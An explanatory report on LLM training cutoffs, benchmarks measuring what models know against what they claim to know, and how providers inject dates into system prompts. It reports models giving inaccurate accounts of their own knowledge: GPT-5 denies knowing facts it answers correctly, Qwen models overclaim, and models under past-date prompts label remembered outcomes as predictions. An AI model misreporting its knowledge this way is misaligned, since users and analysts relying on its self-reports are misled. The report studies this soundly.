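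They recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. The release date is the only firm limit on what a model knows, provided that its weights stay fixed and nobody adds later facts through the system prompt. In practice the two rules may give about the same date, because developers now release models sooner after the cutoff.

### What a model claims to know

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) got around refusals with multiple-choice questions that required an answer. The researchers were studying backtests, in which analysts judge a trading or forecasting method by its results on past data. Their benchmark, FinDendro, contains 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026: monthly figures such as inflation and exchange rates, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions.

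The researchers turned each fact into four prompts with the same candidate answers. For inflation in June 2023, which was 3.0%, these were:

- a value question, which asks for the figure and offers 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%
- a recall question, which offers each figure twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a guess
- a prediction question, which asks the model to predict the figure and again offers each one twice, as an outcome it already knows or as a real prediction
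- a dated prediction question, which adds an instruction to assume that today is 31 May 2023 and to answer as on that date

A model can get some facts right without remembering them. For 47% of the numerical facts, it could pick the right answer by choosing the option closest to the previous month's figure, so Qian and colleagues left these out of the accuracy score. The Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of months, so for its decisions they averaged the accuracy for rises, cuts and no change. Guessing would score about 27% on the remaining 1,340 "controlled" facts.

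| Model | Controlled facts answered correctly | All facts it claimed to know | Correct when it claimed to know | Correct when it said it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5 knew far more than it claimed to, though the headline comparison of 76% with 38% somewhat overstates the gap. GPT-5 knew 76% of the 1,340 controlled facts, but the 38% it claimed to know is out of all 2,226 facts. Based on the paper's other counts, it claimed to know about 45% of the controlled facts, so the gap is about 31 percentage points.

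GPT-5 disclaimed knowledge of facts from well inside its training period. For example, it disclaimed knowledge of Intel's closing price for January 2021, then gave the exact price, $55.51, as a guess. It disclaimed 46% of the controlled facts from the period its knowledge covered, but got 75% of those right. For later facts, where it really was guessing, it got 33% right.

The small Qwen models, by contrast, overstated their knowledge. They reported knowing about 70% of the facts, but their answers were little better than chance. Llama 3.3 overstated its knowledge of economic figures, reporting that it knew 53% of them but getting only 32% right, and considerably understated its knowledge of share prices.

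Share prices account for much of the under-claiming. GPT-5 picked the right price 59% of the time but claimed to know it only 5% of the time. The multiple-choice format may explain part of this gap. Someone who couldn't name Intel's closing price might still recognise it among four options, and could truthfully answer "I don't know this value". Qian and colleagues acknowledge that models may describe their knowledge differently in free text. The distinction hardly matters for a backtest, because recognising a price compromises a forecast as much as recalling it does.

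All four larger models were more accurate on facts they claimed to know than on facts they said they didn't, even among facts from the same period. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 39 for GPT-4o. A model's claim to know a fact is therefore some evidence that it does, but GPT-5's denials are poor evidence that it doesn't know the fact.

### When the knowledge ends and when the claims end

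Qian and colleagues also used the answers to estimate two dates for each model. They set an accuracy threshold halfway between chance and the model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020:

threshold = chance + ½ × (accuracy for 2015–2020 − chance)

For a model that got 77% of the older facts right, the threshold would be 52%. Its knowledge ends in the last quarter in which its accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above that threshold. Its claims end in the last quarter in which it claims knowledge at least half as often as it did for 2015 to 2020.

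| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Self-reported cutoff | Stated cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | July–September 2024 | July–September 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | July–September 2024 | October–December 2024 | July 2024 | none |
| GPT-4o | January–March 2023 | April–June 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | April–June 2021 | January–March 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

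All four dates for GPT-5 are nearly the same. Llama 3.3's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but its claims of knowledge extended another seven quarters. Moving the threshold to a third of the way up from chance barely changed the results for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and left Llama's gap between knowledge and claims at six or seven quarters. GPT-4o's gap grew from one quarter to six, so its figures are much less certain.

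Llama's stated cutoff is ten quarters later than the end of its measured financial knowledge. The stated date is therefore a cautious choice for an analyst who wants to avoid testing the model on anything it might know, and the analyst loses only some usable test data. A user who relied on the same date would expect two and a half years of financial knowledge that the model mostly lacks.

### Telling a model to answer from the past

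Analysts often give a model an earlier date to try to keep it from using memorized information. Qian and colleagues tested this by comparing the prediction question with a version that included a date.

| Model | Claimed to know the outcome, without and with the past date | Answered correctly, without and with the past date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% → 1% | 76% → 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% → 0% | 41% → 41% |
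| GPT-4o | 33% → 4% | 43% → 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% → 46% | 44% → 43% |

Three of the four models almost stopped claiming to know the outcome but answered as accurately as before. The prompt told them to answer as they would have on the earlier date, when nobody knew the result, so it would be unfair to call this dishonest. But following the instruction fully would also have meant getting more answers wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed knowledge more often when given the past date, and the paper doesn't explain why.

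Anyone who took these answers at face value would badly overrate the models' ability to forecast. For the period its knowledge covered, GPT-5 labelled 99% of its answers as predictions when given the past date, and 82% of those predictions were right. For the months after its knowledge ended, when it had to forecast, its accuracy was 39%. In Asai and colleagues' experiment, many of GPT-4o's answers likewise used knowledge from after the cutoff stated in the prompt.

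### Why the methods give different dates

FinDendro dates the end of Llama 3.3's knowledge to mid-2021, while Pęzik and colleagues' LLMLagBench places the model's last change point in September 2023. Both can be right, because they test different kinds of facts. LLMLagBench uses news stories that had each appeared in ten outlets on average, and many of the events would have come up again in later articles. FinDendro uses figures such as the average yen exchange rate in a given month, which few people write about and fewer still mention a year later. A model can describe an event it has read about dozens of times, but it may have seen the exchange rate only once or twice in a table.

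GPT-4o's effective cutoff is early 2023 by the financial test and October 2023 by the news test.

The tests also use different rules to turn a gradual decline into a single date. Pęzik and colleagues have since added newer models to their leaderboard, and the monthly grades show how much the declines vary:

| Events of | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 1.57 | 1.61 |
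| December 2024 | 0.63 | 1.50 |
| January 2025 | 0.14 | 1.09 |
| February 2025 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| March 2025 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| April 2025 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| May 2025 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| June 2025 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge drops off sharply, close to its stated cutoff of January 2025. Claude Opus 4.5's knowledge fades over about five months and is gone by June, although the leaderboard lists a stated cutoff of August 2025. The algorithm puts Claude Opus 4.5's last change point in January, but June is the safer choice for someone who needs a date by which the model has no knowledge.

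One remedy is to report the decline as a period. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) asks 200 multiple-choice questions about each month's financial news and data, half in Chinese and half in English. It fits a line to the results that starts level, slopes down and levels off again, and reports the months in which the decline starts and ends. It repeats the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the questions to see how far the end month moves. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the decline ended in February 2025, the month Anthropic gives as the model's reliable knowledge cutoff.

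Someone who needs a model for one particular use could measure its cutoff for that use alone. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gives a model the same decision with the date shown, hidden or replaced by a different one, and estimates from the model's behaviour how far its relevant knowledge extends. This audit doesn't require access to the model's probabilities or training data.

### Which way the errors run

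The cutoff dates that models give are usually too early. Pęzik and colleagues found at least one change point for each of 34 models. Of these models, 20 gave a cutoff more than a month before their last change point, eight gave one more than a month after it, five gave one within a month of it, and one gave only a year.

The differences are more one-sided when the models' answers are compared with developers' stated cutoffs, which the paper lists for 23 of the models. Seventeen of these models named an earlier date, sometimes only a month earlier, six named the same month, and none named a later one. Of the eight models that named a date later than their measured knowledge cutoff, four were Llama models repeating Meta's stated cutoff. They reported that date correctly but knew little about the final months before it.

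The cutoff a model reports doesn't seem to be based on what it knows. Three DeepSeek models all have their last change point in July 2024, but they reported cutoffs of September 2023, October 2023 and July 2024. Both gpt-oss models reported September 2021, OpenAI's stated cutoff for the much older GPT-3.5. This is consistent with models learning an earlier assistant's cutoff from conversations in their training data. Some models may also repeat a cutoff from the provider's system prompt, whether or not it is correct.

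Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may do better, but two examples are too few to show that the problem is going away. The cutoff GPT-5 reported was one month later than its stated one, and DeepSeek-V3.2 reported July 2024, which falls in the quarter when its measured knowledge ends.

Models err in both directions when reporting whether they know individual facts. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o claimed to know less than they did, while the two Qwen models claimed to know far more. Reporting an accurate cutoff doesn't prevent these errors. GPT-5 dated the end of its knowledge almost perfectly, yet it denied knowing nearly half of the controlled facts from before that date and then answered three-quarters of those correctly.

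## How developers put the date and the cutoff in the system prompt

GPT-5 may have identified its training cutoff so accurately because OpenAI had told it the cutoff date. In August 2025, a programmer complained on OpenAI's developer forum, in a thread titled *TO OPENAI*, about text that the company was adding to GPT-5 requests. The text began with the lines "Knowledge cutoff: 2024-10" and "Current date: 2025-08-15". GPT-5 also gave October 2024 as its cutoff in Qian and colleagues' study, so it was probably repeating the first line.

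Adding the current date and the training cutoff to the system prompt is easy and takes effect immediately, without retraining. But someone has to keep both correct, and the model has to be able to use them.

### From the server's clock to the model's input

OpenAI has published the input format of its openly released gpt-oss models, which it calls harmony, so anyone can follow a date from the clock to the model. Suppose that a company runs gpt-oss on its own server and a user opens a conversation on 28 June 2025:

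1. The company's software reads the server's clock and writes the date as 2025-06-28.
2. It passes the date to OpenAI's harmony library, in a field for the date on which the conversation started.
3. The library fills in a template called the system message. The first line tells the model that it is ChatGPT, the second reads "Knowledge cutoff: 2024-06" and the third "Current date: 2025-06-28". Later lines set how much the model should reason before it answers.
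4. The library adds the company's instructions and the user's question as separate messages, with markers for where each message begins and ends and who wrote it.
5. It converts everything into tokens, the numbered pieces of text that a model reads. Most tokens stand for a word or part of a word, and each marker has its own number, such as 200006 for the start of a message.

In the assembled prompt, the date is a few tokens among hundreds or thousands. The model has no separate input for it, and a wrong date has the same format as a correct one.

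The format of the lines matters too. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on the harmony format, advises customers to copy it as closely as they can, and warns that the models will not work correctly without it. In the OLMo2 experiments, a line giving the year worked almost twice as often in a model that had seen such a line in training as in one that had not.

OpenAI's sample code sets a date but no cutoff, yet its sample system message contains both, so the library presumably fills in June 2024 as the cutoff unless the programmer changes it. This default is harmless for gpt-oss, whose cutoff is fixed, but someone has to remember to update it for each new model.

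OpenAI also ranks messages by authority. The system message comes first, followed by the "developer" message, the user's messages, the model's own replies and, last, the output of tools such as web search. The "developer" is the customer who builds an app on the model, and their message holds what most people call the system prompt. The two date lines are one level above it, in the system message, which the customer of a hosted model doesn't write.

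When instructions conflict, the model is supposed to follow the higher-ranked message. It learned this in training and no separate software enforces it, so some models may apply the ranking more strictly than others. It is also unclear how the ranking applies to dates, because "Current date: 2025-06-28" is a statement of fact, not an instruction. If a customer writes "treat today as 1 July", the model has to work out whether the customer is contradicting the higher-ranked message or just setting up a pretence.

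### When the date in a conversation goes stale

The library's field holds the date on which the conversation started, but the system message labels it "Current date", which is correct only on the first day. For each reply, the software sends the model the whole conversation again, including the system message with the start date. If the user in the example comes back on Tuesday 1 July and asks for a reminder "tomorrow", the model may set it for 29 June, two days in the past.

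Rewriting the line every day would keep it accurate, but changing text near the top of a prompt can be expensive. A model's calculations for each token depend only on the text up to that point, so a provider can store, or cache, the calculations for the opening of a prompt and reuse them for any request that begins with exactly the same text. The model has to recalculate everything from the first difference onward.

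According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, customers pay $0.10 per million tokens to reuse cached text with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a twentieth of the normal price. Sending a 4,000-token prompt a million times would therefore cost $400 instead of $8,000, not counting the initial cost of storing the text. If the prompt opened with the time of day, almost none of it could be reused.

Anthropic puts the date near the end of the prompt in its own apps. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks these prompts on his blog, notes in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* that the date appears only once in Claude Fable 5.1's prompt, a few lines from the end, which makes sense for caching. OpenAI's harmony format puts the date in the third line but includes no time of day, so the text changes only once a day.

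With some newer models, changing the date in the system prompt can also make requests fail. Claude Fable 5.2 rejects a request if the customer's software has edited the system prompt and then sends back reasoning that the model produced later in the conversation. Anthropic doesn't mention dates, but the rule covers any edit to the system prompt, so a program that rewrites its date line at midnight could stop working then.

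It is safer to leave the old line alone and add a new message with the new date. A customer could also give the model a tool that reads the clock. But harmony ranks the outdated "Current date" line first and tool output last, so a model that applied the ranking literally would use the outdated date. A more sensible model would use the clock reading because it is newer. Labelling the line "Conversation started" would avoid the problem.

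### What Anthropic tells Claude about later events

Anthropic publishes the core system prompts of its chat apps. They contain a placeholder called "currentDateTime", which the app's software replaces with the current date and, to judge by the name, the time. Anthropic's *System Prompts* explains that the apps use the prompt to give Claude information such as the current date at the start of every conversation, and that updates to these prompts do not apply to the API. Developers who use the API therefore can't rely on them for the date and should put it in their own prompts.

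The prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, is in English even on the German page, Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). It gives Claude's reliable knowledge cutoff as the end of June 2026. It then asks Claude to answer as a highly informed person from June 2026 would if talking to someone from the current date, and adds rules for what to do about the gap between the two:

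- If an event may have happened after the cutoff, Claude should explain that it often can't know either way.
- If the question is about current affairs, such as who holds an office, Claude should give its latest information, warn that it may be outdated and suggest a web search.
- If a user makes a claim about something after June 2026, Claude should neither confirm nor deny it unless it can search.
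- Claude should mention its cutoff only when it is relevant.

The third rule addresses a common mistake. If a user mentions a product released in August, a model trained on earlier data might respond that no such product exists. The fourth is meant to prevent warnings about the cutoff in answers where it makes no difference. But Anthropic also asks Claude to warn users wherever newer developments could have superseded its knowledge, which could apply to many questions, so Claude has to judge when a warning is worth including.

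OpenAI's sample system message for gpt-oss gives the model its cutoff and the current date but no instructions about later events, so how the model treats them depends on its training. Anthropic's July 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 5 has about 140 words on the subject. The April prompt for Opus 4.7 used well over 200 words for much the same rules.

Claude has two cutoff dates, and Anthropic puts only the reliable one in the system prompt. The training data for Sonnet 4.6 ran about five months past that date, so Anthropic's instruction not to agree with or deny claims about later events covered months that the model had some data on.

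Anthropic also warns Claude that the user can switch models mid-conversation, so earlier messages giving a different cutoff may be accurate. Without this warning, a model could mistake the previous model's cutoff for its own or say the earlier messages were wrong.

Claude reads more than the published text. What appears to be a newer edition of Anthropic's *System prompts* describes each published prompt as one version, used in some chats with web search turned off, which fits the repeated advice to turn web search on. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about its instructions, it listed unpublished blocks for particular features, including one on web search. A model's description of its own prompt is weak evidence, but such a block could easily contain further instructions about dates.

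### Facts that Anthropic added by hand

Anthropic has sometimes written individual facts into the prompt when a general rule about outdated knowledge was not enough. The best-known example is in the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6, published on 5 February 2026, which told the model that Donald Trump was the current president of the United States and was inaugurated on 20 January 2025. Willison (2026) compared the two prompts in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* and found that Anthropic had dropped the line for Opus 4.7 in April.

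Willison says the line was there because Opus 4.6 would otherwise deny that Trump was president. The model had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election, and its cutoff made it likely to reject the fact of a real second term. He says the line was removed because Opus 4.7 has a later reliable cutoff, January 2026.

The cutoff can't be the whole explanation, because the inauguration came before it. Anthropic considers Opus 4.6 reliable through May 2025, four months after Trump took office, and its training data ran to August. A more likely cause is the shortage of recent text, which also makes models' sense of the year lag behind their data. Opus 4.6 had learned from years of text in which Joe Biden was president and only a few months of text in which Trump was president again. By January 2026, a full year of newer text had accumulated. If this is right, a model can need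 to be told about a major event even if it happened during its training period, and telling it the correct cutoff would not give it that information.

Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), a French page, reproduces the Claude Opus 5 prompt in English. The prompt contains a longer notice about events after the model's training cutoff at the end of May. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended access to both three days later to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Without the notice, Opus 5 would have followed the general rule and neither confirmed nor denied the suspension.

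The notice tells Claude to confirm the suspension and explains that the events happened after its training data ended, so the notice is its only source for them. It also warns that things may have changed since, and tells Claude to look for newer information when it can search. The line about the presidency, as Willison quotes it, has no such warning. It would have stayed in the prompt, whether or not it was true, until someone at Anthropic edited it.

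Adding facts to the system prompt by hand works only for a few subjects that many users ask about. For everything else, the model has to rely on the training cutoff, the current date and the general rules.

### Why OpenAI adds text that customers didn't ask for

Anthropic uses these prompts in its own apps. OpenAI has also added dates to API requests, where customers expect to control what the model reads. Most of the evidence comes from users who noticed odd behaviour and got the models to repeat their hidden instructions. Such reports can be mistaken or incomplete.

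In an early case, customers using GPT-4o mini found that something was adding the sentence "You are trained on data up to October 2023" to the end of their system prompts. They discussed it in a forum thread titled *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*. One of them called it a shame because they would expect this in ChatGPT but not in the API.

A reply confirmed the practice. The unnamed writer refers to OpenAI as "we", so was probably a member of staff. According to the reply, GPT-4o mini couldn't identify its knowledge cutoff without the sentence and was more likely to make mistakes about events from the last year. The reply gives no figures. The sentence would plausibly help, because a model given its cutoff can call an event too recent instead of answering from older facts or making something up. But the sentence left out the current date, so the model still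 couldn't work out how long ago October 2023 was.

The poster in the *Unwanted injection* thread wrote that OpenAI could either (a) insert the sentence automatically or (b) document that customers needed to add it and hope that they all read the documentation. The poster then wrote that OpenAI "went with option (b)". This must be a slip for (a), because the poster confirmed in the same post that OpenAI was inserting the sentence automatically. The reasons given also fit (a): tokens for GPT-4o mini were cheap, and OpenAI wanted the model to work without extra effort from customers.

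The poster admitted that not documenting the change was a mistake and promised to suggest a page listing every such addition. According to the post, OpenAI's usual policy for the API was to give customers more power, including the power to make mistakes, and this change was a small exception.

With GPT-5, OpenAI began adding the current date as well. On 15 August 2025, Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, sent the model the words "current date" through the API, with no system prompt, and got the correct date back. When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the same date in French, so his prompt had not replaced the hidden text. A model is very unlikely to guess the exact day, so the correct answer is much stronger evidence of hidden text than a model's account of its own instructions.

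The hidden text quoted in the *TO OPENAI* thread has the same two lines as the harmony format, followed by advice to avoid heavy formatting because an app might not be able to display it. The programmer who posted it objected to the whole addition, saying it was for inexperienced customers and got in the way of serious applications. But it also gave GPT-5 the current date from the first request, even if the customer had never thought about dates.

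### A cutoff fourteen months too early

An automatically added cutoff line saves customers trouble only if it is correct. According to dmarkin's forum report, the hidden prompt for GPT-5.4 included the current date but wrongly gave the cutoff as June 2024. Using the fixed snapshot from March 2026 instead of the general name "gpt-5.4" did not avoid the error.

A participant who reproduced the error thought the hidden prompt might well be responsible and promised to raise it with "the team" and post any news. The thread contains no further news from them.

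The error seems to have carried over to GPT-5.5. In May 2026, a user reported in the forum thread *Stealth Model Swap?* that the model gave its cutoff as June 2024, both in OpenAI's coding tool Codex and on the ChatGPT website. Someone replied that the documented cutoff was 1 December 2025 and that the problem apparently had not been fixed. The table compares these user-reported figures for the OpenAI models with Anthropic's published prompts.

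| Model | Cutoff in the provider's text | Documented cutoff | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | October 2024 | September 2024 | 1 month late |
| GPT-5.4 | June 2024 | 31 August 2025 | 14 months early |
| GPT-5.5 | June 2024, inferred from the model's answer | 1 December 2025 | 17 months early |
| Claude Opus 5 | end of May 2026 | May 2026 | none |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | end of June 2026 | June 2026 | none |

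June 2024 is also the cutoff in the sample message for gpt-oss. OpenAI may have reused the template for its newer models without changing the date, but this is a guess, and OpenAI used a different date for GPT-5.

The error probably affects answers, since the cutoff in a prompt changed what GPT-4o would answer in Paleka and colleagues' example. Customers can write the correct cutoff in their own instructions, but those instructions have lower priority than the hidden text.

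The wrong cutoff also undermined the GPT-5.5 user's trust in the product. The user thought the answers had gotten worse over the previous 48 hours, and took "June 2024" as a sign that OpenAI had secretly switched to an older model. An outdated line in a template is a simpler explanation for the date, though it wouldn't explain a drop in quality.

### When OpenAI's date conflicts with the customer's

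Even a correct date can cause problems if the customer wants the model to use a different one. In February 2026, a programmer described such a case on the forum, in *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*. The programmer was testing an assistant that reads search results from a particular day and picks the next suitable date for an appointment. For a fair comparison, the model had to use the same current date in every run.

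On 12 February 2026, the programmer told four models to act as if the date were 6 February and asked each one to give the date and note anything confusing.

| Model | Date given | The model's notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 February | no ambiguity |
| GPT-5 mini | 12 February | two dates conflict; follows the system message |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6 February | the instruction sets the date |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 February | none |

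GPT-5 mini detected that the programmer's instruction conflicted with the date in the system message, and it followed the system message, which OpenAI ranks higher. The programmer could not override OpenAI's message, so they asked for an option to turn off the injected date or, preferably, replace it, so that test prompts would exactly match the prompts in real use.

GPT-5.2 may have given a seemingly better answer because its hidden text did not contain the same conflict. Another participant posted what they believed to be that text. It has no line for the date or the cutoff, and it tells the model to treat its rules as defaults that the customer can override. Either difference would explain why the model found no ambiguity. However, the quotation may be incomplete, and the programmer reported only one answer from each model. If OpenAI left the date out for GPT-5.2, it had put the date back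 by GPT-5.4, according to dmarkin.

A programmer in Bogotá reported on the forum, in *Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context*, that OpenAI's web search tool adds its own UTC date, which can conflict with the date in the system prompt. At 10:39 p.m. on Thursday 13 August 2026, the programmer gave GPT-5.6 Luna the local date and time in the system prompt and asked what day it was. The model answered correctly. When the programmer sent the same request with the search tool attached, the model answered Friday 14 August, although it had not run a search.

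Attaching the tool had increased the input from 61 tokens to 4,497. When the programmer asked whether the input contained any other statement about the date, the model quoted a sentence from the hidden text that gave it as 14 August. That was correct for the server, which used UTC, the international reference time, but it was still 13 August for the user in Bogotá, five hours behind.

The error would recur every day. In Bogotá, the UTC date is a day ahead from 7 p.m. until midnight, about a fifth of the day. In a time zone eight hours behind UTC, such as California's in winter, it is ahead for a third of the day. East of Greenwich, the UTC date can be a day behind, so a user in Tokyo would get yesterday's date until 9 a.m. The programmer had already found real conversations in which the model put the next day's date in plan titles and reminder confirmations.

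The model kept answering with the UTC date despite all of the programmer's workarounds. The programmer marked their own date as the authoritative local time, repeated it after the user's question, added the time zone, moved the date to a different field and had the model reason for longer. They also gave the search tool the user's time zone through OpenAI's user location setting.

In the first half of this test, GPT-5.6 Luna accepted the customer's date when no tool was attached, which suggests that the plain conflict from February no longer affects every OpenAI model. OpenAI may have stopped adding a date to ordinary requests for this model, or trained it to prefer the customer's. But the customer's date and time were the real local ones, and it was still the same day in Bogotá, so a test with an invented date might turn out differently.

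The programmer asked OpenAI to make the search tool use the user's time zone or provide a way to override its date. Failing that, they wanted OpenAI to document that the tool adds a date, much as the poster in the GPT-4o mini thread had proposed. Until then, an app that sets reminders would do better to work out what "tomorrow" means in ordinary code, which can read a clock, before sending the request to the model.

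## What a supplied date improves for users and what it leaves unchanged

Some tasks need only the current date. Others also need the model's cutoff, or facts newer than its training data. Suppose three people ask GPT-5.4 questions on Thursday 3 September 2026, with web search turned off. Its stated cutoff is 31 August 2025. The table assumes a model that isn't given the date answers as if the present were close to its cutoff.

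| Question | No date | Current date only | Current date and cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| How old is someone born on 10 June 1990? | 35, a year too young | 36 | 36 |
| Did the finance minister really resign last month? | Probably says no, having no record of a resignation in mid-2025 | May still say no, having no record of one in August 2026 | Can work out that August 2026 is a year past its data, so it can't tell |
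| What is the newest iPhone? | The newest one of August 2025 | The same phone, perhaps with a warning | The same phone, with a warning that a year of releases may be missing |

As with ages, a model needs the current date to work out how long remains before a deadline. If a shop accepts returns for 30 days and a customer bought a coat on 20 August, a model can calculate that the last day is 19 September, but it can't tell the customer that 16 days remain unless it knows that today is 3 September. Knowing the date also narrows "next Friday" to 4 or 11 September, but English speakers disagree about which one the phrase means, so the model may still have to ask.

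### Mistakes with the right date in view

A model that has the date can still use it incorrectly. In mid-January 2026, Futurism (2026) asked several chatbots whether 2027 was next year. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said no, stated the correct date, added that next year would be 2027, and then withdrew its first answer. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, made the same mistake and corrected it. Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, also had the right year but said that 2028 was next year and 2027 the year after. Gemini 3 answered correctly.

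Claude and ChatGPT both answered "No" before giving the year. They were trained mostly on text in which 2027 was at least two years away, which may have determined the first word. The OLMo2 experiments make this plausible, because changing the year a model gave often didn't change its use of tense. Both chatbots corrected themselves after giving the year, so working out the answer first would probably have helped. But one reply from each chatbot can't show how often the mistake occurs.

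### When an unfamiliar event may be real

American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, on 3 January 2026. Hours later, WIRED (2026) asked several chatbots about the capture for *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen". In passages that the AI critic Marcus (2026) quotes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, it also blamed the confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation. Perplexity, an AI search service, also rejected the premise, although it said its information was from late 2025.

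Claude had no record of the event either and gave its cutoff as January 2025. It then searched the web and summarised the morning's news.

A model's cutoff determines how strongly its ignorance of an event should count as evidence that the event didn't happen. Suppose a reported event is as likely to be real as invented. If it would have happened well before the cutoff and was so big that the model had a 99% chance of learning about it, having no record of it lowers the odds that it is real from 1:1 to 1:100. If it would have happened after the cutoff, the model would have no record of it either way, so the odds stay at 1:1. ChatGPT's cutoff was September 2024, so it was missing about fifteen months of events. An invasion is unlikely in any given month, so ChatGPT had reason to doubt the report but not to flatly deny it.

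Marcus blames the technology, because a language model on its own has no information from after its training. Columbia University's Tow Center, which studies digital journalism, disagrees in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When the center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the center concludes that ChatGPT is inconsistent about when it searches. The center calls this a defect because OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT will search when a question requires it.

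The two explanations are compatible. The model lacked information about the event because of its cutoff and didn't get any because it didn't search. Neither explains why it denied the event instead of expressing uncertainty. OpenAI added the cutoff to GPT-4o mini's prompts to reduce mistakes about recent events. If ChatGPT's prompt had the two date lines that OpenAI adds to GPT-5 requests, the model denied the event despite having all the information it needed to identify the gap between its cutoff and the current date.

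### When the model has both the old fact and the new one

A model can also give an outdated answer even when it has learned the newer one. A date could then help without a search, by making the model choose the newer fact. Direct comparisons of the same questions with and without the true date are rare, but *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) makes one with models from 2026.

Phan and Nguyen tested models on a reform that changed thousands of facts at once. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34 and abolished its districts. The province of Bình Dương, for example, became part of Ho Chi Minh City. Phan and Nguyen first asked 67 models about places in the merged provinces while mentioning the reform, and 20 models gave the new province at least half the time. They then asked models that knew about the reform which province a ward belonged to, naming the ward and its old district,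 and counted the answers that gave only the old province. The table shows the results with the models' step-by-step reasoning turned off. The date was always the same, close to the day of the test.

| Where the model got the date | Answers with only the old province |
|---|---|
| No date in the prompt | 78–100% |
| "Today is …" in the system prompt | 68–100% for ten of twelve models; 31% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 19% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
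| An earlier message or the result of a date tool | 69–99% |
| "As of …" at the start of the question | 10–86% for seven of eight models; 1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 |

Putting the date in the system prompt, where it usually goes, had little effect on most models. Putting it in the question had a much larger effect. GPT-6 named only the old province 74 percentage points less often when the date was in the question than when it was in the system prompt.

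Putting the date in the question was even more effective with reasoning, and seven of eight models then never gave only the old province. When the date was in the system prompt instead, GPT-6 and Moonshot's Kimi-K3 gave only the old province 70–78% of the time, even with reasoning.

Phan and Nguyen suggest that a date in the system prompt establishes the current date, while one in the question limits what the user is asking about. The wording of the questions supports this, since someone who names an abolished district might want the province it used to belong to, so the old answer isn't plainly wrong. When Phan and Nguyen used the wards' new names instead, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 usually gave the new province first, even without being given a date. A DeepSeek model still gave the old province for 82% of the new names that had also existed before the reform, so the wording doesn't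 explain its errors.

A date tool helped even less than a date in the system prompt, because models rarely used it. With reasoning off, five of the six models with the tool never called it unless told to. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, called it for 29% of the questions and gave the old province every time.

Users can add a date to their own questions. For three recent Claude models, adding the Vietnamese for "currently" worked as well as adding a date. But a date can also lead a model to answer as if something had changed when it hadn't. With a date, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 were about 20 percentage points less accurate on wards whose province had stayed the same, and placed some of them in a neighbouring province.

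The comparison covers one reform in one language, with 80 questions per condition and a single run of each. Phan and Nguyen designed the date tests after seeing their first results, and some providers may have added their own date to the "no date" prompts. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the large differences between positions.

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, found the same preference for old facts in four small base models. They used 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as a company appointing a new chief executive. In 4–10% of the changes whose newer name a model could produce, the model preferred the old name until the question included a date. A one-line date prefix recovered the newer name in 61–81% of those cases. This rate is partly a result of how the cases were selected, since all of them were ones in which a dated question favoured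 the newer name.

A date can't supply a new fact that the model never learned. *RealTime QA* (2022) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on about 30 news questions a week for six weeks, with and without the date in the question. Without search results, adding the date lowered its multiple-choice score from 45.8% to 39.7%. With search results, dating both the question and the articles raised the score from 65.9% to 69.3%, a difference of about six questions. GPT-3 is now very old, and other measures in the same test moved in different directions.

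### Telling a model that it is an earlier year

Researchers have tested false dates, such as those used in backtests, more often than true ones. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B that their memory ended on 31 December of a chosen year. They counted a success when a model's answer moved to fit the earlier cutoff, and tested three kinds of question:

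- 675 questions about facts that had changed, such as who was president of the United States (82.5% success)
- 303 words with new meanings, such as "TikTok", which once meant only the sound of a clock (70.0%)
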